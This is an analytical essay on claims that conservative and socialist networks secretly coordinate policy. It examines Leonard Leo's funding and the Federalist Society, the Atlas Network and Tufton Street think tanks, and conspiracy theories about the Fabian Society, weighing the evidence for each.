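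The gift-tax exemption was fairly new. The IRS had opened examinations of five donors to 501(c)(4) groups in 2011, and tax lawyers disagreed about whether such gifts were taxable. Congress exempted the gifts in December 2015, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *The Gift Tax and Contributions to Section 501(c)(4) Organizations*. A commentary from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, proposed two ways to close the gap. Congress could treat a gift of shares to a 501(c)(4) as a sale, as it already does for gifts to super PACs, or it could impose gift tax on donations to both kinds of group.

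Donors on the left can use the same rules. In September 2022, less than a month after the news about Seid, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia announced that he was giving most of the company to the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) that works on climate change. Axios' *The ultimate billionaire tax dodge* (2022) described both gifts as attempts to "bend democratic institutions to their will". The main difference is that Patagonia's founder announced his gift, so the public could debate it immediately.

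Leo has presented his fundraising as an effort to catch up with the left. The reporter Ken Vogel told the radio station KCRW that Leo had probably overtaken the left with this gift. The sum was larger than what the 15 most politically active Democratic-aligned nonprofits spent in 2020, according to a Times analysis that Truthout cited. But Leo can spread the money over many years, so comparing it with one year of spending somewhat overstates his advantage.

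The gift to Marble did not create the Supreme Court's conservative majority, though people often cite the trust as proof that money captured the Court. The Senate confirmed Barrett, the last of Trump's three justices, in October 2020, and the trust received its cash the following March. The gift can pay for later campaigns and lawsuits.

The Federalist Society made Seid's $1.6 billion donation possible but did not receive it. Eugene Meyer, the Society's longtime director, introduced Seid to Leo, hoping that Seid would donate to the Society. Leo instead cultivated Seid as a funder of his own operations, according to a Politico story that House Administration Committee Democrats reposted as *Leonard Leo used Federalist Society contact to obtain $1.6B donation* (2023). As a charity, the Society could not have used the money in elections, but its contacts helped Leo, who worked there, raise money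 for groups that could.

### "All picked by the Federalist Society"

The Society says in its defence that it takes no positions on cases, legislation or nominees, and that it regularly invites liberals to the debates it hosts. Presidents choose judges and the Senate confirms them, in public. Trump did not hide where he got the names of his potential Supreme Court nominees, and voters could read his list before the 2016 election. He was more open in this respect than earlier presidents, who gave no such list.

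All of this is accurate, and the best research suggests that it helps explain why the Society became influential. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles used internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how conservatives built their legal institutions. He found many false starts, such as the conservative law firms of the 1970s, which stayed too close to local businesses to develop a coherent legal programme. Teles warned against the "myth of diabolical competence", the belief that opponents planned everything that eventually worked for them.

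On his account, the Society gained from doing so little. Because it took no positions, it kept libertarians and social conservatives together, and the people who met there could pursue lawsuits and nominations through other groups. The Society can therefore truthfully say that it did not campaign for Brett Kavanaugh, although many of its leading members did.

Amanda Hollis-Brusky, also a political scientist, studied members who had reached positions of power. In *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), she followed them through major constitutional cases as litigators, brief writers, clerks and judges, and compared the ideas in their speeches and articles with the Court's opinions. She found that the network had supplied much of the reasoning for some large changes in the law, including those on gun rights and campaign finance. She also argued that it acts as an audience for judges, since a conservative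 justice who drifts leftward will face criticism from people whose respect he wants.

The Federalist Society's influence is real and more specific than a membership count can show, but it works through argument and reputation. Liberal law professors have long influenced liberal judges in the same way. Liberals founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 partly because they envied the Federalist Society's method.

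At a congressional hearing, the Republican Jim Jordan asked Hollis-Brusky whether conservatives had "captured the courts". She declined to say, but called the appearance of capture "certainly reasonable" given the Society's large role in nominations, Courthouse News reported. She was right to hold back, since neither *Captured Courts* nor her research identifies rulings that the judges' own legal reasoning cannot explain. They do show that a small network gained unusual influence over who became a judge, and that unnamed donors paid for part of the campaign to confirm them. People can reasonably object to both without believing that anybody bought a ruling.

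### The Senate subpoena and the District of Columbia inquiry

The first official inquiry into Leo's role grew out of a scandal about gifts to justices. ProPublica had reported that Justice Samuel Alito went on a luxury fishing trip with Singer and Leo in 2008 and did not disclose it. Singer has had business before the Court at least ten times since the trip, according to JURIST's *US Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenas Federalist Society president* (2024), whose headline misidentifies Leo as the society's president. Alito said he had followed standard practice.

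Senator Dick Durbin, the Democratic chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had been asking Leo for information since July 2023. The committee voted along party lines on 30 November to authorise subpoenas for Leo and Crow. Some Republicans accused the Democrats of breaking procedural rules, according to Marianas Variety's *US Senate panel chair issues subpoena in Supreme Court ethics probe*. Durbin issued Leo's subpoena the following April. Leo rejected it the same day, calling it part of "the left's dark money effort to silence and cancel political opposition", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Conservative activist rejects Senate subpoena* (2024).

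Leo refused to comply, and the Senate never voted to enforce the subpoena. Enforcement required a vote of the full chamber, where Republicans could block it, and they won control that November. Democrats regain control on 3 January 2027 and could try again. Leo has never had to tell the committee what he knew about the justices' travel, so the public depends on reporters for the facts, though his silence is not evidence of wrongdoing.

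The inquiry in the District of Columbia concerned Leo's income. The 85 Fund, a charity aligned with him that received $117 million in anonymous funding in 2021, had paid at least $43 million to his for-profit public relations company. In 2023 the liberal Campaign for Accountability complained to the IRS that Leo was illegally enriching himself. That August, Democracy Now! reported, citing Politico, that the District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, was investigating. By then the fund had moved from Virginia to Texas.

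A charity may legally hire a company owned by one of its associates if it pays a fair price for real work. Whether the $43 million was legal therefore depends on what the charity received in return. According to Politico, Jordan and another House Republican, James Comer, demanded Schwalb's files on Leo in October 2023, and Schwalb refused to hand them over.

Conservatives suspected a double standard. The Washington Examiner's *DC attorney general closes investigation into left-wing dark money network* reported that Schwalb later closed an investigation into a left-wing network with ties to his office, while the one into Leo seemed to continue. His office would not confirm or deny either investigation. More than three years after the first reports, no finding against Leo has become public, and the accusation of self-enrichment remains unproven. Such self-enrichment would have wronged the fund's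 donors and the tax system, but it would be little evidence that the courts are captured.

### Trump's break with Leo

Leo's position as an adviser depended on Trump's goodwill, which he lost. On 28 May 2025 a three-judge panel of the Court of International Trade ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers in imposing sweeping tariffs. The next day Trump wrote that he had used the Society's recommendations "openly and freely", but then realised that it was "under the thumb of a real 'sleazebag' named Leonard Leo". He complained of bad advice on "numerous Judicial Nominations", in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025).

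The ruling was an odd reason to blame the Society. The panel's only Trump appointee had worked for a Democratic lawmaker and then for one of Trump's trade officials, according to The New York Times' *Trump Bashing the Federalist Society Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025). Trump had better grounds for resenting Leo, since a group with ties to Leo was among those suing over the tariffs, the ABA Journal reported. Some of the president's allies soon joined the attack.

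Judges whom the Federalist Society helped to select, including justices, have ruled against some of Trump's second-term policies, so they evidently do not take orders from the president who appointed them. Whitehouse's version of the capture charge, in which the judges serve rich donors, fits these rulings better, because donors who favour free markets tend to dislike tariffs. But many judges object to Trump's tariffs because they think that only Congress may impose taxes.

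Trump kept nominating the Society's members. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) found from Senate questionnaires that the first five judicial nominees of his second term were all members who had joined in law school or early in their careers. Five is a small sample, but it suggests that a Republican president has few other sources of nominees. The changes were in who recommended nominees and how much personal loyalty counted. Around the time of the break, Trump chose Emil Bove, his former criminal defence lawyer, for an appeals court, which The Washington Times (2025) read as a possible shift from traditional conservatives to loyalists.

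Those categories overlap. In 2026 Trump nominated Justin Smith, one of his personal lawyers, to the Eighth Circuit appeals court. McNeil (2026), in *8th Circuit nominee Justin Smith is deeply entrenched*, reports that Smith had recently served on the boards of four groups linked to Leo. By then Trump no longer listened to Leo, but people from Leo's network could still become judges.

Leo also kept his money and his seat as co-chair of the Society's board. In January 2026 the Concord Fund, formerly the Judicial Crisis Network, filed papers to dissolve in Virginia. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, found that other groups with ties to Leo were taking over its work. One of them, the Lexington Fund, had registered "Judicial Crisis Network" as an alternative name a few days earlier. The Lexington Fund had reported only $305,000 in grants and contributions at the end of 2024, yet in 2025 it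 gave nearly $3.3 million to a single political committee. Nobody outside the Concord Fund knows why it closed, but voters who had learned to recognise its name would have had to learn the names of the groups taking over its work.

On 2 December 2026 the Senate confirmed 35-year-old Jesus Osete, the 300th judge of Trump's two terms (Global Rift, *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More*, 2026). Trump appointed 234 of the 300 in his first term, before he turned on Leo. At the start of December at least 13 more nominees were waiting for a committee vote, and Republicans were hurrying to confirm as many as they could before Democrats took over the Senate. That change will probably restrict Trump's choice of judges far more than his break with Leo did.

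## The Atlas Network, Tufton Street and the charge of disguised coordination

The Atlas Network's partners, nearly 600 think tanks in about 100 countries, have much weaker ties than the groups around Leonard Leo, which were all connected to him. Each partner has its own board, staff and donors, but critics still describe them as a single campaign under hundreds of names. Critics make a similar charge against the think tanks around 55 Tufton Street in London, which are within a few streets of each other.

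Suppose ten think tanks in ten countries publish reports against a sugar tax within a few months. The reports could look alike under any of four explanations. A head office may have ordered them, in which case there should be an instruction somewhere, and a penalty for any think tank that refused. The ten may have coordinated as equals, in which case they probably left minutes, shared drafts or an agreed timetable. Nine may have imitated the first without any contact, because its report got good press, and borrowed its argument, often along with its figures and mistakes. Or all ten may simply believe such taxes are wrong, and would have written much the same thing if they had never heard of each other.

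### How Atlas multiplies think tanks

Antony Fisher, who had made his money from battery chickens, wanted to repeat the success of the IEA, his London think tank. In 1979 he asked Margaret Thatcher, Hayek and the economist Milton Friedman for letters endorsing "a proliferation of the IEA idea", and with their support he raised the money to set up Atlas. In a chapter of *Nine Lives of Neoliberalism* (Plehwe, Slobodian and Mirowski, 2020), Marie-Laure Djelic and Reza Mousavi used Atlas's newsletters and annual reports to reconstruct what happened next.

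At first Fisher did much of the work in person. He gave the economist John Goodman $20,000 to start a think tank in Texas, and went to Lima to tell Hernando de Soto how to structure one there. He advised new institutes to stay out of party politics and refuse government money. In 1983 he circulated a fifty-page guide of dos and don'ts, and by 2000 Atlas had put its instructions online, with sample bylaws and a detailed plan for an annual dinner.

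Atlas's conferences, which began in Vancouver in 1983, let newcomers meet donors and each other. Atlas later added a training academy that teaches fundraising and marketing, a contest in which think tanks pitch projects to win $25,000, and an annual prize of $100,000.

Atlas can steer its partners most directly through grants. Since the early 2000s it has awarded many of them by competition, often on a theme. Between 2002 and 2004, thirty institutes got $10,000 grants to promote private solutions in health and welfare. Djelic and Mousavi argue that such contests let Atlas "nudge" partners towards the issues it thinks important. No partner had to apply, but a small institute short of money could see which subjects attracted funding. Atlas still offers themed grants. *Tech, Freedom, and Innovation Fund*, a 2026 listing on Kindora, a site for grant-seekers, describes a fund for partners working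 on innovation policy, with three deadlines a year.

Most of this is organised imitation. Atlas teaches people to copy a model that worked in London, and says so.

### What a grant is worth to a partner

The encyclopedia entry *Atlas Network* reports that Atlas took in $24.3 million and spent $25 million in 2024, and it puts the number of partners at 581. Atlas Network's *Financials* reports more than $11 million in grants that year, over two-fifths of the spending. An equal split would give each partner about $19,000, but many partners get nothing in a given year. In 2014, when Atlas had roughly 450 partners, 177 recipients shared $4.34 million, an average of about $24,500.

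More recent figures are somewhat higher. Kindora's *Atlas Economic Research Foundation*, which uses Atlas's legal name, reports a median grant of about $34,000. Intellispect, another database built on tax filings, lists 254 grants since 2015 totalling $9.4 million, an average of about $37,000. Both probably cover mainly American recipients. Intellispect's total is less than Atlas gave in 2024 alone, so it must leave out most of the money. A typical grant is therefore likely between $25,000 and $35,000.

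The Fraser Institute, a large Canadian partner, has annual revenue of $10.6 million according to Cause IQ, so such a grant would be about 0.2% to 0.3% of its income. The share would be about 3% for a partner with $1 million a year, and 17% to 23% for a new institute with two employees and $150,000 a year, enough to make its director wary of displeasing Atlas. Grants of this size can't buy the obedience of large partners. Atlas's influence over a small partner is strongest in the partner's first years, when Atlas may also have trained the director and supplied the rulebook.

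The money that reaches Atlas is harder to trace. Between 2020 and 2024, Atlas received $25.7 million in recorded grants, according to Grantable's *Atlas Economic Research Foundation*. The John Templeton Foundation, long its main supporter, gave $9.3 million. Another $8.7 million, about a third of the total, came through Vanguard Charitable and DonorsTrust. Both run donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unnamed.

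The recorded donations don't support the view of many critics that Atlas is an offshoot of the Koch network. DeSmog's *Atlas Network (Atlas Economic Research Foundation)*, a profile by a website that investigates opponents of climate policy, lists $29.1 million in gifts over several decades, less than 3% of it from the Koch foundations and institute. The tobacco company Philip Morris is a better example of a donor with an interest. DeSmog cites a report that the company gave more than $475,000 in 1995, when Atlas's budget was around $2 million.

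### What Lee Fang found in Latin America

The best-known exposé of Atlas is Lee Fang's *Sphere of Influence*, published by The Intercept in 2017. Fang attended Atlas's Latin American forum in Buenos Aires and went through records from three continents. Alejandro Chafuen, then Atlas's president, talked to him freely and was proud that Atlas had trained people who by then sat in Argentina's government or led Brazil's street protests. Chafuen had met one of them when that person was 17 or 18.

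Fang's strongest evidence concerns corporate money, and includes statements by the people running the network that describe the disguise and why donors would pay for it. In a proposal for Atlas, Fisher wrote that to influence opinion, think tanks had to "avoid any suggestion of vested interest or intent to indoctrinate". Chafuen later explained in a lecture that Pfizer would not sponsor surveys on health, nor would Exxon sponsor surveys on the environment, because nobody would believe them, but a think tank could publish the same survey and get press coverage. Journalists in Chile found that Atlas-backed think tanks had lobbied against smoking rules without disclosing their tobacco funding.

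Fang also called Atlas a "quiet extension of U.S. foreign policy", a stronger claim than his documents support. A 1982 letter from a federal agency invited Fisher to propose conferences that it might co-sponsor. Later, Atlas partners received grants through the National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit funded largely by the US government. A grant letter for one partner, the Venezuelan think tank Cedice, listed advocating "a change in government" among the grant's purposes, and Cedice's director signed a decree supporting the failed coup of 2002. This is serious evidence about Cedice and Washington, but none of the documents Fang quotes is an instruction from Atlas to Cedice. Atlas says it takes no government money itself, which could be true even if its partners took a lot of it.

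Brazil had perhaps three active libertarian think tanks in 2007 and close to 30 ten years later. Helio Beltrão, who led one of them, compared them to a football team, with academics in defence, "cultural guys" in midfield and politicians up front. He counted the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 as a goal. His comparison describes much the same division of labour as Richard Fink's production line, and it is good evidence that the Brazilian groups coordinated with each other. But Brazil also had a vast corruption scandal and a deep recession, and millions of people had their own reasons to protest. Chafuen made the more modest claim that a crisis creates a demand for change and trained people are ready with policies. Atlas probably had more effect on who led the protests than on whether they happened.

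The Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, who thanked Atlas in a 2014 video, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025. By then millions of Venezuelans had voted for the presidential candidate she backed, and grants to a Caracas think tank can hardly explain that support.

### The Voice referendum and New Zealand's government

In an October 2023 referendum, about 60% of Australian voters rejected the Voice, a proposed Indigenous body that would advise Parliament. Research by Jeremy Walker, a Sydney academic, on Atlas's Australian partners made the network widely known during the campaign, according to *Secrecy and the climate disinformation industry* in Pearls and Irritations. Two prominent opponents of the Voice, Warren Mundine and Senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, had both worked with the Centre for Independent Studies, an Atlas partner.

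These ties show that some leading campaigners came from the same institutions, and the Australian public had good reason to want to know about them. They are weak evidence that Atlas ran the campaign or decided the result. The main opposition party came out against the Voice six months before the vote, and no Australian referendum has passed without support from both major parties. A grant earmarked for the No campaign, or a plan drafted with Atlas staff, would be much stronger evidence.

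The accusation spread to New Zealand, where a three-party coalition took office that November. The Standard, a left-wing political blog, said journalists should investigate the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group, and "their backers like Atlas". It cited the Union's campaign against Three Waters, the previous government's plan to remove water services from local councils' control. Critics also noted that David Seymour, leader of the coalition's libertarian party, ACT, had once worked for think tanks in Canada, including an Atlas partner.

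The new government did scrap Three Waters, but all three of its parties had promised voters they would. In April 2025, Parliament voted 112 to 11 against Seymour's most controversial bill, which would have redefined the principles of the country's founding treaty with the Māori. Both of ACT's coalition partners opposed the bill, so any foreign network directing the government had very little control over those two parties.

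### "Little consensus"

Atlas replies that its partners are independent and often disagree. When reporters asked in December 2024 about Exxon's past donations, its chief executive, Brad Lips, answered that by the time he took over in 2009 there was "little consensus" among partners on climate change. He had decided, he said, that it should not be a focus for Atlas. DeSmog quotes the statement in full, along with a record that fits it poorly:

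- In April 2009, according to Greenpeace, Atlas gave more than $100,000 towards a Danish think tank's study that opponents of clean energy used against President Obama.
- In May 2010 Atlas co-sponsored a conference of climate sceptics in the United States.
- In 2015 it shortlisted an Australian partner for its main prize, for a campaign against the country's carbon price.

The grant may predate Lips's decision, but the conference and the shortlisting are harder to dismiss. None of this amounts to Atlas commanding its partners. A prize rewards work that a think tank has already done, but several hundred others can also see from it what kind of work Atlas admires. Partners could be free to disagree about the climate and still notice which side won awards.

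Atlas's partners have also defended themselves. In 2022 the Guardian and the Narwhal, a Canadian news site, published an article saying that a "conservative US network" had undermined Indigenous energy rights in Canada. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, the partner concerned, answered that Atlas supplied "a fraction of 1 percent" of its revenue, that it had never asked Atlas to fund the project in question and that no donor directed its work. The percentage is believable for a think tank of its size, and it rules out the idea that Atlas bought the project, but not training, advice or shared plans, which cost very little.

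*Atlas asunder* (2024), by the political scientist Srdjan Vucetic, is the best test of how much partners disagree. Vucetic analysed 146 documents that 52 partners published between 2017 and 2022. He found that the partners shared the same core beliefs and attacked the left while mostly ignoring the radical right, even where the radical right threatened principles they profess. His summary of the study for CIPS, *Neoliberal Thinkers in the Age of Trump* (2024), adds that the pattern held across regions and that few partners openly sided with authoritarians.

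So the partners agree more than Atlas suggests, at least on the large questions. But Atlas chooses partners who already favour free markets, and any network that selects members for a shared belief will look uniform. To separate Atlas's influence from this selection effect, someone would have to compare what think tanks published before and after they joined, or compare partners with similar think tanks that never joined. Vucetic did not design the study to do this.

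The sociologist Karin Fischer counted some 475 institutions that Atlas had "launched or nurtured". *Neoliberal Think Tank Networks* (2018), which introduces the Global Dialogue series containing her count, describes the think tanks as "connected and coordinated across borders". The connections are well documented, and Fischer could find many of them in Atlas's public directory. Coordination is clear in some of Atlas's projects, such as books that partners write, translate and distribute together, but much less clear in any particular national campaign. An essay from the left-wing transform network argues that scholars can study organised free-marketeers like any other social force, and rejects the view that they are "akin to a conspiracy".

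Atlas shared members, speakers and donors with the Mont Pelerin Society, the invitation-only club that Hayek founded in 1947, and held its early workshops alongside the Society's meetings. Djelic and Mousavi note, however, that an invitation to the workshop did not get anyone into the Society's meeting. Popular accounts are often less careful. The newsletter writer lucyham29, in *the atlas network talking about itself*, reports that people consider the Society to be Atlas's "steering committee", but that label would fit only if the Society made decisions that Atlas then carried out.

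Professional reporters can make the same mistake. Westervelt and Dembicki (2023) describe Atlas in *Meet the Shadowy Network Vilifying Climate Protestors* as "behind the effort" to brand climate activists as extremists. "Behind" could mean that Atlas ordered the effort, paid for it or once trained some of the people involved, and readers will usually assume the first.

### Nine groups around Tufton Street

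The London groups are easier to investigate because they are few and their staff know each other. 55 Tufton Street is a townhouse near Parliament that has housed campaigns against taxes, climate policy and membership of the European Union. British journalists use the address as shorthand for a wider set of organisations, including the IEA, whose offices are round the corner. Several of these organisations are Atlas partners. Some have received the lowest marks from campaigners who rate think tanks on funding transparency.

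In 2018 Shahmir Sanni, a former Brexit campaign volunteer, told reporters that Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, had broken the spending limits. His employer, the TaxPayers' Alliance, dismissed him. In the legal case that followed, Sanni alleged that nine groups held regular meetings at Tufton Street to agree on a common line. He named the Alliance, the IEA, the Adam Smith Institute, the Centre for Policy Studies, Civitas, the Global Warming Policy Foundation, Leave Means Leave, BrexitCentral and the office of Peter Whittle, a politician from the anti-EU party UKIP.

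Investigators of Atlas rarely have an insider's account like this. If Sanni was right, nine spokespeople could repeat an agreed message on nine programmes, and listeners would think they had heard nine separate opinions. Charities and trade unions hold such meetings too, but they often campaign under a coalition's name, so the audience knows they are acting together. The Alliance conceded Sanni's case in November 2018 before it reached a full hearing, so no tribunal tested his account of the meetings. Minutes or circulated talking points would confirm his account, but it would still describe coordination among allies, since none of the nine could give the others orders.

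That summer a reporter from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, secretly recorded Mark Littlewood, the IEA's director general. The reporter posed as a representative of American agricultural investors who wanted to influence Brexit. Littlewood said that the IEA was in "the Brexit influencing game" and that donors could get to know ministers on first-name terms. He suggested that donors could help shape the content of research, though its conclusions would always favour free trade. The IEA denied selling access and said it kept editorial control.

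The recording shows what Littlewood, the head of an educational charity, thought a donor would want to hear. His sales pitch was to an invented client, so the recording can't show that any real donor got what he described. His remark about conclusions is also more honest than it sounds, since the IEA's authors already believed in free trade.

In February 2019 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gave the IEA an official warning over a report on trade after Brexit. The Commission considered the report too one-sided and political for an educational charity. The IEA disputed this, and the Commission later withdrew the warning. Both sides in the wider argument cite the episode, but it concerned the balance of a single publication and did not settle whether the IEA had sold access or coordinated with its neighbours.

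### The Truss budget

When Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, she made Matthew Sinclair, a former head of the TaxPayers' Alliance, her chief economic adviser. Ruth Porter, who had run the IEA's communications, became her deputy chief of staff. On 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an independent forecast of their effects. The IEA welcomed the package. Tim Montgomerie, a Conservative commentator, wrote that the IEA had "incubated" Truss and Kwarteng as young MPs, and that "Britain is now their laboratory".

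Within days the pound had fallen to a record low against the dollar, and the Bank of England was buying government bonds to protect pension funds. The government abandoned most of the cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

Critics saw the budget as evidence that Tufton Street had captured the government. The think tanks did have influence, and they had placed people where they could shape policy. But Truss and Kwarteng had co-written a book in 2012 calling for a smaller state, and Truss had spent the summer promising tax cuts to the party members who elected her. Their shared belief is enough to explain the budget without anyone having commanded or deceived them, and the think tanks had promoted that belief openly for years. The IEA had been happy to take credit for an earlier prime minister. After her victory in 1979, Thatcher wrote to Fisher that it had created "the climate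 of opinion which made our victory possible", in a letter quoted by The Intercept.

Truss's failure left the Tufton Street groups without their friends in Downing Street, but they kept their place in public life. In her resignation honours she gave seats in the House of Lords to Porter and Matthew Elliott, who had co-founded the TaxPayers' Alliance and run Vote Leave. Littlewood left the IEA and in 2024 helped launch Popular Conservatism, a movement within the Conservative Party that Truss supported. In January 2026 Lord Frost, Boris Johnson's former Brexit negotiator, became the IEA's director general.

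## The Fabian Society as an object of conspiracy theories

The Fabians did much of what critics suspect the Tufton Street groups of doing, but a century earlier, and they boasted about it in print. They sold tracts for a penny and took their proposals to Liberal, Conservative and later Labour politicians. In 1895 Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the couple at the centre of the Society, helped found the London School of Economics (LSE). The money came from £20,000 that a member had bequeathed for "propaganda and other purposes", according to the Society's own history, which appears in LittleSis' *Fabian Society*. The Society sent a delegate to the meeting that created the forerunner of the Labour Party in 1900, and 229 of its members won seats in the House of Commons in 1945. The Society says that every Labour prime minister has been a Fabian.

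A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a group's secret plan. Unusually, most of the accurate material in conspiracy theories about the Fabians came from the Fabians themselves.

### Shaw's boasts

The Society's best publicist was the playwright George Bernard Shaw, who told its early history in a penny tract, *The Fabian Society*. He wrote that the Fabians had pulled every string they could reach among London's Liberals, and that this produced a majority on the first London County Council "full of ideas that would never have come into their heads" without the Fabians. Shaw also described walking into a Liberal association in St Pancras and demanding a place on its executive. About ten astonished members elected him on the spot.

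Half a century later, Eric Butler's *Fountainhead of the Socialist Conspiracy* (1949) quoted both stories as proof of a plot. Butler was an Australian campaigner who also promoted the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to record a Jewish plan to rule the world. He hardly needed to embellish Shaw, who had written as if admitting to a successful scheme.

Shaw had reason to exaggerate, because other socialists accused the Fabians of wasting their time on Liberals and he wanted to show results. In his doctoral thesis, the historian Eric Hobsbawm later disputed the early Fabians' claims to have originated the Labour Party. Shaw's tract is good evidence of what the Fabians were trying to do but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Most people would count the St Pancras story as infiltration, though an association that ten people could hand over was of little value.

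The Fabians' own word for their method, "permeation", added to the suspicion. *Varieties of Permeation*, a scholarly chapter on their strategies, distinguishes Shaw's version from Sidney Webb's. Roughly, Shaw wanted to get inside Liberal organisations and pull their radicals leftwards, while Webb wanted to give well-researched proposals to anyone in office. Webb's version is ordinary policy advice, but the word suggests something seeping in unnoticed. The online text *Milner-Fabian Conspiracy* has a chapter called "Fabian 'permeation' or Socialism by stealth".

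### The wolf, the tortoise and the window

The Society took its name from Fabius, a Roman general who wore down Hannibal's army by avoiding battle. Its emblems included a tortoise, with the motto "When I strike, I strike hard", and a wolf in sheep's clothing.

Vanesha Singh, who worked for the Society, wrote in its *Fabian Review* (2018) that the wolf in sheep's clothing on the Society's emblem stood for advancing socialism gradually instead of by violent revolution. That is a generous reading, since the disguise implies deception. More likely the early Fabians were making fun of what their enemies thought of them. A blog post, *Fabian Society* (2025), took the emblem and the motto literally: "They told us exactly who they were from day one." People who read the joke as a confession will probably dismiss any denial as concealment, so the Society has no useful way to respond.

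The wolf appears most famously in a stained-glass window that Caroline Townshend, a Fabian artist, made in about 1910. Donnelly, the LSE's archivist, says the window is in the style of a Tudor family memorial. In it, Shaw and Sidney Webb hammer out a new world on an anvil, with the wolf above them, while the Society's secretary works the bellows. Smaller figures of other Fabians line up below, including the novelist H. G. Wells, thumbing his nose at the rest. The inscription reads "Remould it nearer to the heart's desire", a line from Edward FitzGerald's translation of Omar Khayyam.

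Most accounts credit Shaw with the window's design. In Woman and Her Sphere's *Suffrage Stories* (2017), the historian Elizabeth Crawford wrote that she had found no original evidence for or against this. She did find a newspaper item from November 1911 reporting that Townshend had made the window for her cousin Charlotte, Shaw's wife. The newspaper wrote that the window conveyed "a good deal of humour and not a little kindly satire".

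A 2010 blog post, *The Fabian Window Exposes the Jesuits of Socialism*, gives a different history: "For thirty years the window was privately displayed to the socialist inner circle." The post is right that the window shows the wolf, the two blacksmiths and the inscription, and it may well be right that Shaw commissioned it. Its claim that he wanted the Fabians to be "the Jesuits of socialism" sounds like him, but it does not name the friend to whom he supposedly said so.

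The story of the window's private display is invented. *The Sketch*, an illustrated magazine, printed a picture of it in January 1911. The window stayed uncollected in Townshend's studio until she died in 1944. From 1947 it hung in Beatrice Webb House, a conference centre in Surrey opened by Prime Minister Clement Attlee. Thieves took it in 1978, and it surfaced in Arizona and later at Sotheby's before Tony Blair unveiled it at the LSE in 2006. The "thirty years" may be a garbled version of the 31 years that Times Higher Education reported it spent at the conference centre.

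The post also describes Shaw and Webb as "about to smash the world", although the inscription reads "remould" and blacksmiths use anvils to shape things. The word "smash" makes the reformers look destructive. The theory depends most on the inner circle, for which there is no evidence, because without it the window is a private joke that a national magazine printed.

### From Nesta Webster to the John Birch Society

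The idea of a hidden inner circle is older than most writing about the Fabians. Nesta Webster, an English novelist who became a prominent fascist, wrote a series of articles called "The Jewish Peril". According to Conspiracy Watch, she turned the vague claims of the *Protocols* into a lasting story for the British right. In 1924 she published *Secret Societies and Subversive Movements*, which blamed a long line of hidden orders for revolution and unrest. *The socialist network* (Webster, 1926) described the socialist organisations of her own day. Later writers could fit the Fabians into this scheme as the latest hidden order, with or without the antisemitism.

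To American anti-communists after the Second World War, the Fabians' gradual, respectable socialism seemed to explain how the US government had grown enormously since the 1930s even though the country had no large socialist party. In 1960 the Veritas Foundation, a group of very conservative Harvard alumni, published *Keynes at Harvard*, which treated the economics of John Maynard Keynes as Fabian socialism in disguise. Keynes was a lifelong Liberal who knew several leading Fabians.

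The foundation credited the book to Zygmund Dobbs from the 1962 edition onwards. According to History News Network's *Keynes at Harvard* (2005), it is perhaps the best-known statement of the idea that Keynes's homosexuality explains his economics. The article's author remembered seeing a copy in a John Birch Society bookshop. The society believed communists had penetrated much of American public life, and its publishing house, Western Islands, published the fullest version of the Fabian conspiracy theory, *Fabian Freeway* (Martin, 1966). In a chapter that a blogger reposted as *Chapter 4 Chosen Instrument* (2013), Rose Martin called the Fabian Society "as nearly invisible as possible" and "the directing force of Socialism" in Britain and its empire.

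Martin was right that Fabian ideas spread abroad. They shaped the economic policy of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, and attracted the young Lee Kuan Yew, who later led Singapore. But Lee came to think Fabian socialism was impractical and blamed it for part of Britain's economic decline, which he would have been unlikely to do if the Fabians were directing him. The LSE, where Martin thought colonial Fabians were trained, also employed the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek from 1931, so if the Webbs meant the school to prove the case for socialism, they had lost control of it within a generation. Hayek was still on its staff in 1949, when he published the article that free-market networks treat as their founding strategy.

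### Glenn Beck, Ben Carson and a judge

By 2010 the American broadcaster Glenn Beck had brought the theory to a mass audience. That October he told his radio listeners that "Fabian socialists" had brought the country to its present state, then warned them to avoid a "deep dark conspiracy tunnel", according to Media Matters (2010), a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

In September 2018 Ben Carson, a member of President Trump's cabinet, used the Fabians to explain why a professor had accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault. He told a conference that people "going all the way back to the Fabians" had wanted to change America. He said they needed to control education, the media and the courts (quoted in Political Wire's *Carson Blames Kavanaugh Allegations on Socialist Plot*, 2018). LeBlanc (2018) pointed out in *Ben Carson ties Kavanaugh allegation to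 centuries-old socialist group* that the Society has no American chapter. The last one, founded in Boston in 1895, closed long ago. Carson offered no evidence connecting the accuser with any Fabian.

Hayek had made a similar point about teachers and journalists, but as a reason for his own side to copy the socialists.

The theory returned to Britain after the Court of Appeal, in August 2025, overturned an order that would have moved asylum seekers out of a hotel in Epping, near London. People noticed that one of the three judges, Lord Justice Bean, had once chaired the Fabian Society, and that more than half the cabinet were members. Social media users wrote of a "Fabian Cabal" running the country. Pollard replied in *The truth about the Fabian Society* that the Society boasts about its members on its website and lets anyone join for £5.90 a month. He had been its research director in the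 1990s and had worked with Bean.

People can reasonably ask whether a judge with a political past should hear a politically charged case. The judge who made the original order had been a Conservative parliamentary candidate, and Pollard noted that this seemed to bother nobody. The claim that Bean was acting for the Fabians needs further evidence, such as a Fabian position on the hotel. The Society's rules forbid it to hold collective policies beyond its general socialist aims, so members have no official position to follow. Its members have included politicians who agreed about very little, such as Tony Benn and Tony Blair.

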